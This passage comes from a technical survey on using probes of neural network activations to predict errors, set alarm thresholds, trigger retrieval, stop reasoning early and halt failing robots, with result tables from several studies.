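Ashuach and colleagues' probes all use states from no later than the end of the question, so their results do not show what a model's states add once it has written an answer. The gain could be larger then, because probes usually work best at the answer's tokens. But an outside predictor also benefits from seeing the answer, since it can check it against its own knowledge. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, self-prediction went from a slight advantage to a slight disadvantage when the predictors could see the answer.

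In their tests on cybersecurity questions, Li and colleagues read the network's states at the answer. For Llama on multiple choice, these states still gave a gain of 0.039 (95% confidence interval 0.026 to 0.052) when the baseline included the full response, which is solid evidence of a gain over this baseline. However, the baseline represented text by counts of words and short strings of characters. A language model given the same response might close some of the gap.

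Their task of recalling catalogue identifiers has the opposite problem, because the baseline may be too strong. For Qwen, a classifier using only the identifiers in the answer predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.983. The same identifiers could appear in training and test data, so the classifier could partly memorize which ones do not exist. Li and colleagues also turned each identifier into a statement that it exists and probed the model on that statement. This raised the hidden-state score from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain over the baseline only rose from 0.002 to 0.004. The states might add more on identifiers that the baseline had never seen, but the data do not allow an estimate.

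Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question controls for the question's topic and difficulty. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, hidden states from early in the reasoning still separated such pairs. A closer test would apply the same probe, at the same answer tokens, to the network that wrote the answer and to an equally capable network reading it. It would then check whether both networks' states together predict errors better than the reader's alone.

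## Acting on the score: rejecting, retrieving and stopping a robot

An error score is useful only if it changes what happens next. A program can withhold a doubtful answer, as Chen and colleagues did when they filtered an image classifier's outputs. It can also ask a person, look for more information or stop a robot. Each response has a drawback when the output was right, so someone has to decide how high the score must be before the program responds.

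### Setting the threshold

Suppose the score p is a calibrated probability that an output is wrong. Let M be the cost of acting on a wrong output and A the cost of a needless intervention. Doing nothing costs pM on average. Intervening costs (1 − p)A, if an intervention always corrects an error and costs nothing in that case. Intervening is therefore cheaper when

p > A / (A + M)

If a wrong calendar command does nine times as much harm as a needless confirmation question, the program should ask whenever p is above 0.1.

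This rule fails if the scores are not calibrated. Isotonic regression, a common remedy, uses held-out cases to fit a non-decreasing step function from raw scores to error rates. Suppose four equally large groups of cases, in order of rising score, have error rates of 10%, 30%, 20% and 60%. The middle two groups are out of order, so the method merges them and gives both an error probability of 25%.

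The resulting probabilities also depend on how common errors were in the held-out data. Suppose 10% of those outputs were wrong, but only 1% are wrong in use, and the probe's scores are distributed as before for both wrong and correct outputs. The odds of an error are then 11 times lower at every score, so an output previously given a 0.50 probability of error should now get 0.08.

### A worked example from driving

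*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors an object detector for self-driving cars that works on laser scans of the road. The monitor predicts whether the detector has missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. It summarizes each channel of the detector's activations by five statistics (mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles). A small convolutional network then processes the summaries of four scans taken half a second apart.

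The detector missed something in 918 of 6,019 test scans, or 15%. The table combines the monitor's false-alarm rates with two assumed penalties for a missed error, measured against a penalty of 1 for a false alarm.

| Setting | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Total cost, miss costs 5 | Total cost, miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms | 0 | 0 | – | 4,590 | 18,360 |
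| 50% recall | 459 | 1,219 | 27% | 3,514 | 10,399 |
| 80% recall | 734 | 2,561 | 22% | 3,481 | 6,241 |
| 90% recall | 826 | 3,275 | 20% | 3,735 | 5,115 |
| 95% recall | 872 | 3,872 | 18% | 4,102 | 4,792 |
| Alarm on every scan | 918 | 5,101 | 15% | 5,101 | 5,101 |

If a miss costs 5, the best of these settings is 80% recall, which is 24% cheaper than having no monitor. If a miss costs 20, the best is 95% recall, but that is only 6% cheaper than raising an alarm on every scan. (Yatbaz and colleagues set the thresholds on the test scans themselves, so a threshold chosen in advance would probably hit its target recall less exactly.)

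Now suppose the detector improves and misses something in only 1% of scans, while the monitor keeps the same recall and false-alarm rate. With error rate π, recall R and false-alarm rate F,

share of alarms that are right = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

At 50% recall, the false-alarm rate F is 0.239, so the share of alarms that flag real errors falls from 27% to 2%. In 6,019 scans, the monitor would catch 30 errors and raise about 1,420 false alarms. A miss would have to be 47 times as bad as a false alarm for this setting to be worth using, compared with less than 3 times at the original error rate.

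The monitor's AUROC is 0.704, or 0.686 when it is given a single scan. The detector's own confidence has an AUROC of only 0.436, which is worse than guessing. Confidence is a weak baseline here because Yatbaz and colleagues measured it by the highest box score in the scan. Scans with a miss tend to contain more objects, which tends to raise that score. Counting the detected objects might predict misses fairly well, but the comparison does not include that baseline. Early and middle layers gave the best results, while a layer nearer the output reached only 0.637 on its own.

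For camera images, Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, compared several monitors of this kind. Theirs uses a small transformer to weigh features from four stages of the detector. The others read only the last stage, a design that Yatbaz and colleagues had used earlier, or only the output confidences. The AUROC values for two detectors, DETR and Faster R-CNN, were:

| Monitor reads | KITTI, DETR | KITTI, Faster R-CNN | BDD100K, DETR | BDD100K, Faster R-CNN |
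|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidences | 0.854 | 0.735 | 0.798 | 0.701 |
| Last stage | 0.891 | 0.793 | 0.774 | 0.697 |
| Four stages | 0.912 | 0.842 | 0.805 | 0.716 |

On KITTI's driving scenes, internal features help considerably. On BDD100K, which is larger and more varied, features from the last stage do slightly worse than the output confidences, and features from all four stages together add only 0.007 to 0.015.

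The monitor with the best AUROC can still be the worse choice at a particular threshold. For DETR on KITTI, the four-stage monitor missed 21% of the scenes with errors, compared with 6% for the last-stage monitor. A lower threshold would catch more errors but also cause more false alarms.

### Looking something up

For a language model, a high error score can trigger a search. Liu and colleagues built such a controller on BEATRICE, their detector that combines several kinds of internal signal:

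1. The model answers from memory, and BEATRICE scores the answer. Isotonic regression turns the score into a probability that the answer is correct.
2. If the probability is at least 0.6, the controller returns the answer without searching.
3. Otherwise it retrieves three passages from Wikipedia. The model answers again, and a version of BEATRICE trained on answers with passages scores the new draft.
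4. If the draft also falls below 0.6, the controller searches again with the question and the latest answer, keeping only new passages. It stops after four rounds and returns the draft with the highest score.

Liu and colleagues used development data to choose the threshold and number of rounds that gave the most exact answers within a limit on the average number of generations.

In one case, the controller was asked which gemstone the Moonstone is in Wilkie Collins's novel. The model first answered "Moonstone", with a probability of 0.57. After a search, it correctly answered "Diamond", with a probability of 0.90.

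The table shows average results for Qwen3.5-9B over six sets of questions. An exact match has the same words as the reference answer, and F1 measures how much the words of the two answers overlap. Probing-RAG also uses a probe to decide when to search, while SeaKR generates many answers to measure the model's uncertainty.

| Method | Exact matches | F1 | Generations per question |
|---|---|---|---|
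| No search | 23.9% | 0.303 | 1.0 |
| One search for every question | 37.0% | 0.451 | 1.0 |
| SeaKR | 34.6% | 0.434 | 13.6 |
| Probing-RAG | 37.7% | 0.462 | 2.6 |
| BEATRICE controller | 40.8% | 0.484 | 3.6 |

The controller scores 3.8 points higher than a single search but needs more than three times as many generations. On HotpotQA, its 33.2% exact matches are well below SeaKR's 39.0% and Probing-RAG's 36.4%. On MuSiQue, it scores 0.2 points lower than SeaKR, a difference of one question out of 500. On TriviaQA, it has slightly more exact matches than a single search (75.8% against 75.7%) but a lower F1 (0.812 against 0.818), because one search is usually enough for these questions.

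With Gemma 4 E4B as the base network, the controller again had the best averages, with 31.9% exact matches compared with 30.4% for Probing-RAG. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from internal signals, because the comparison does not include the same four-round loop with softmax confidence in place of BEATRICE. Searching again with a better query could help whichever score is used.

### Stopping a chain of reasoning

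Reasoning models often keep reasoning after they have reached the right answer. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues used a probe to judge intermediate answers and stopped the model at the first one that scored high enough. This reduced token use by 24% without lowering accuracy.

The threshold for stopping depends on how much further reasoning would improve accuracy. Stopping at an answer that is 85% likely to be right loses accuracy only if the model would be right more than 85% of the time after continuing. On hard problems, continuing may correct many wrong answers, so the threshold should be higher. The threshold also has to suit the type of problem, because the probe was less well calibrated on problem sets it was not trained on.

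A probe can also predict the outcome before the model has produced an answer. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, averaged a model's activations over the first 128 tokens of its solution to a math problem. A linear probe on this average predicted, with an AUROC of 0.78, whether the finished solution would be right. A program could abandon attempts with low scores and start again. Restarting would help if the attempt had begun badly, but not if the score was low only because the problem was hard.

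### Thresholds with a guarantee

In some applications the costs are hard to state, and what people want is a limit on false alarms. Conformal prediction derives a threshold with such a limit from past successes. For a robot, one records n successful runs of a task and notes the highest failure score in each. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these n values, with

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here α is the permitted false-alarm rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 runs and α = 0.1, k is 18. A new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when ranked with those 19. It raises an alarm only if it ranks in the top two, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%.

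This argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new runs is equally likely. New lighting or a new task can break this assumption. The guarantee does not limit missed failures, so even a score unrelated to failure can satisfy it. The limit on false alarms holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a threshold from one unlucky set can produce a false alarm rate above α.

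Small samples also limit the choice of α. With 10 runs, k exceeds 10 when α is below 1/11, so no finite threshold has the guarantee.

### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk. The robot carries out part of the chunk, and then the model outputs a new one. These models often fail on tasks they were not trained on, and a failing robot can break things or hurt someone.

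*SAFE* (2025) introduces an error predictor for these models. It reads the activations of the last layer before the model turns them into movements, and combines them into one vector per planning step. One version feeds each vector to a small neural network and adds up the outputs over time. Another uses an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step. Both train on runs labeled only as successes or failures, so every step of a failed run counts as a failure, including the early steps before anything went wrong.

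To test the predictor on unfamiliar tasks, the paper trains it on some tasks and holds out others entirely. The real-robot data consist of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, with 30 successes and 30 failures each. Three tasks were held out in each of five random splits. The AUROC values were:

| Detector | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
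|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, small network | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.868 | 0.642 |
| *SAFE*, LSTM | 0.823 | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.587 |
| Distance to stored activations | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.802 | 0.595 |
| Spread of ten sampled actions | 0.713 | 0.708 | – | – |
| Lowest token probability | 0.558 | 0.616 | 0.537 | 0.486 |

The distance method uses no trained classifier and instead checks whether a step's activations lie closer to those of past failures or past successes. Its good results suggest that the activations themselves separate failures from successes. The last row covers only two of the four simulated settings because the other models do not output tokens. On new tasks with a real robot, *SAFE*'s score falls to 0.642, and its lead over the distance method is smaller than the standard deviation between splits, which is about 0.06.

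In LIBERO, one of the two simulators, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs always last longer than successful ones. A detector that only counted elapsed time would therefore appear perfect. To remove this cue, the paper compares all runs of a task at the length of that task's shortest run.

Alarms can come very early. With one model in LIBERO, *SAFE* flagged 40% of the failures after the first step, before the robot had done anything wrong. The opening scene and the instruction may have been enough to show that the task was difficult, just as a question alone can be enough to predict a language model's errors. In two examples with the real robot, however, the alarm came only after the robot had frozen or dropped the object.

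*SAFE* uses a conformal threshold that varies during a run, because scores often rise with time. The paper calibrates it on familiar tasks and applies it to new ones, so the runs are no longer exchangeable. The false-alarm rate stayed close to its target in two settings but exceeded it in three others.

### Learning from successes only

Collecting failures can damage the robot, and no collection covers every way to fail. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, describe FIPER, which needs only successful runs. It was built for robot models that each learn a single task, and it combines two signals:

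- Unfamiliar observations. A fixed network with random weights computes numbers from the robot model's encoding of the camera images. A second network learns to reproduce these numbers on successful runs. On unfamiliar scenes its predictions are usually worse, and the size of the error is the score.
- Uncertain actions. FIPER samples many action chunks for the same scene and measures their entropy. Variance would be misleading, because a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right may have two very different plans and be sure of both.

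FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. Requiring both makes sense because the robot can handle some unfamiliar scenes, and its actions can be briefly uncertain during a successful run.

Römer and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, three simulated and two real. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm, was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier method. The output signal, action entropy, scored 0.74 alone and the internal observation signal scored 0.67, so the output signal was stronger, but adding the internal one still improved accuracy. Alarms for detected failures came on average after 30% of the maximum run length.

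These figures come from a threshold without a conformal guarantee. It caught 91% of the failures but also flagged 35% of the successful runs. The results for all three kinds of threshold were:

| Threshold | Guarantee | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate quantile for each step | no | 91% | 35% | 30% of run |
| Conformal band over time | yes | 72% | 16% | 47% of run |
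| Constant conformal threshold | yes | 59% | 13% | 45% of run |

Even the two thresholds with a guarantee flagged more successful runs than their limits of 1% to 10% allowed. The test runs included successes in deliberately altered scenes, which the guarantee does not cover. The real tasks also had only 10 successful runs for calibration, too few to support any tested limit below 10%.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) also uses no failure data, but it raises an alarm if either of two signals is high. The first is the distance of the last layer's activations from those on the training data. The second is how much two successive action chunks disagree where they overlap in time, which can be measured without access to the network's internals. On a block-placing task, disagreement clearly beat activation distance, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.95 against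 0.73 for one robot model and 0.92 against 0.83 for another. On a drawer task, activation distance did better with both models (0.90 against 0.83, and 0.69 against 0.62).

### Warning before the failure

AUROC does not measure whether an alarm comes early enough to prevent a failure. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, therefore count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes at or before the moment of failure, which a language model marked on video. They also drop everything after that moment from the training data, arguing that later steps teach a probe to recognize a run that has already failed rather than one that is about to fail.

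They measured the share of failures caught in time, averaged over all false-alarm rates up to 40%. A score unrelated to failure would average about 20%.

| Test | *SAFE*, LSTM | Trained only on steps before the failure |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 40.4% | 40.2% |
| New combinations of familiar elements | 41.2% | 47.0% |
| New skills | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| New tasks, real robot | 25.1% | 25.8% |

In simulation, the new probe does better where the test differs most from the training tasks, but on the real robot neither probe is far above chance.

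To choose the threshold, Podolinsky and colleagues set a maximum false-alarm rate α and a minimum share β of failures to be caught in time. Their procedure tests many candidate thresholds on held-out runs and keeps those that meet both targets with 90% confidence. If none qualifies, it returns no threshold, so the user knows in advance that the probe is not good enough. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the targets.

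Whenever the procedure returned a threshold, it met both targets on familiar tasks. On new tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of those experiments. An ordinary conformal threshold met its target in 57% to 71% of experiments on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on new ones. The conformal guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, so the 57% to 71% result does not violate it. The comparison is also biased towards the new procedure, because it leaves out the experiments in which that procedure returned no threshold.

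With both targets in place, one can also put a lower limit on the share of alarms that are right:

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

For α = 0.2 and β = 0.6, at least 75% of alarms are right if half of all runs fail. If only 5% of runs fail, this minimum drops to 14%.

After an alarm, the robot can stop or change course. In one demonstration, the probe raised an alarm before a simulated robot put a bowl into the wrong compartment of a rack. The program paused the robot, moved its arm towards the correct side and let it continue. The robot then completed the task. Podolinsky and colleagues showed several such examples but did not measure how often the correction works.

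### What a probe costs

Once trained, a probe adds very little computation. A linear probe on a hidden state with 4,096 entries needs 4,096 multiplications, while a language model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 8 billion for every token. Sampling ten more answers to measure their agreement raises the total computation to about eleven times that of one answer, although the samples can run in parallel.

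The difference in speed matters more for robots, because a late decision can cause a failure. *SAFE* adds less than a millisecond per step. Sampling ten action chunks instead of one takes 1.5 times as long with one robot model and 2.2 times as long with another. Seligmann and colleagues could test the sampling methods only on recordings, because drawing 32 samples per step was too slow to do live.

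Labelled data is usually the larger expense. *SAFE*'s real-robot experiments needed 780 runs, half of them failures. But labelling the runs can be cheap. Podolinsky and colleagues spent about one cent per failed run to have a language model mark the time and type of failure. Their probe then trained in seven seconds.

### When the base network changes

A probe's weights apply to specific entries in one network's activations. Another network may represent the same information in different directions, even if it has the same architecture. Bakker and Louizos found that ordinary probes did no better than chance when moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, although the two models have the same number of layers and the same hidden state size.

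Their solution is to describe each input by its relation to a fixed set of examples, called anchors, instead of by the activations themselves:

1. Choose several hundred anchors (300 for trivia and math) and run them through both models.
2. For each input x, join the hidden states of all layers into one long vector g(x).
3. Compute the angle between g(x) and the vector of each anchor aⱼ:

rⱼ(x) = arccos( g(x) · g(aⱼ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aⱼ)‖) )

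4. Train a linear probe on these angles in one model, then apply it unchanged to the other.

With 300 anchors, every model yields 300 angles, whatever its size. The new model needs no labels and only has to process the anchors once. If several older models are available, Bakker and Louizos use the probe that transfers best among those. The AUROC values, averaged over target models, were:

| Data | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchor probe, same model | Anchor probe from another model |
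|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, two options | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| SciQ, two options | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| MATH, first 128 tokens | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

In the multiple-choice rows, the probe predicts which option is correct, so a program would still have to compare that prediction with the model's choice to detect an error. Only the MATH row tests prediction of the model's own errors, and there the transferred probe does as well as an ordinary probe trained on the target model. Problem difficulty may explain much of this result, since Ashuach and colleagues found that other models' states predict a model's math errors about as well as its own states do.

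Transfer can also fail. On MATH, probes from the other models scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on GPT-OSS's own states scored about 0.785, so those states did contain the information. The low TruthfulQA average comes mainly from Llama 3.2 3B, where transferred probes scored near chance even though the model's own probe worked well. Detecting either failure would have required labelled examples from the new model, so skipping labels is risky even if training no longer needs them.

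Smaller changes to a model can also make a probe less accurate. Bakker and Louizos trained probes for unsafe requests on two Qwen models and then fine-tuned the models to refuse more. The anchor probes kept more of their accuracy than ordinary ones. But even if a probe ranks cases as well after an update as before, it needs a new threshold if the updated model makes fewer errors, because a larger share of the probe's alarms will then be false.
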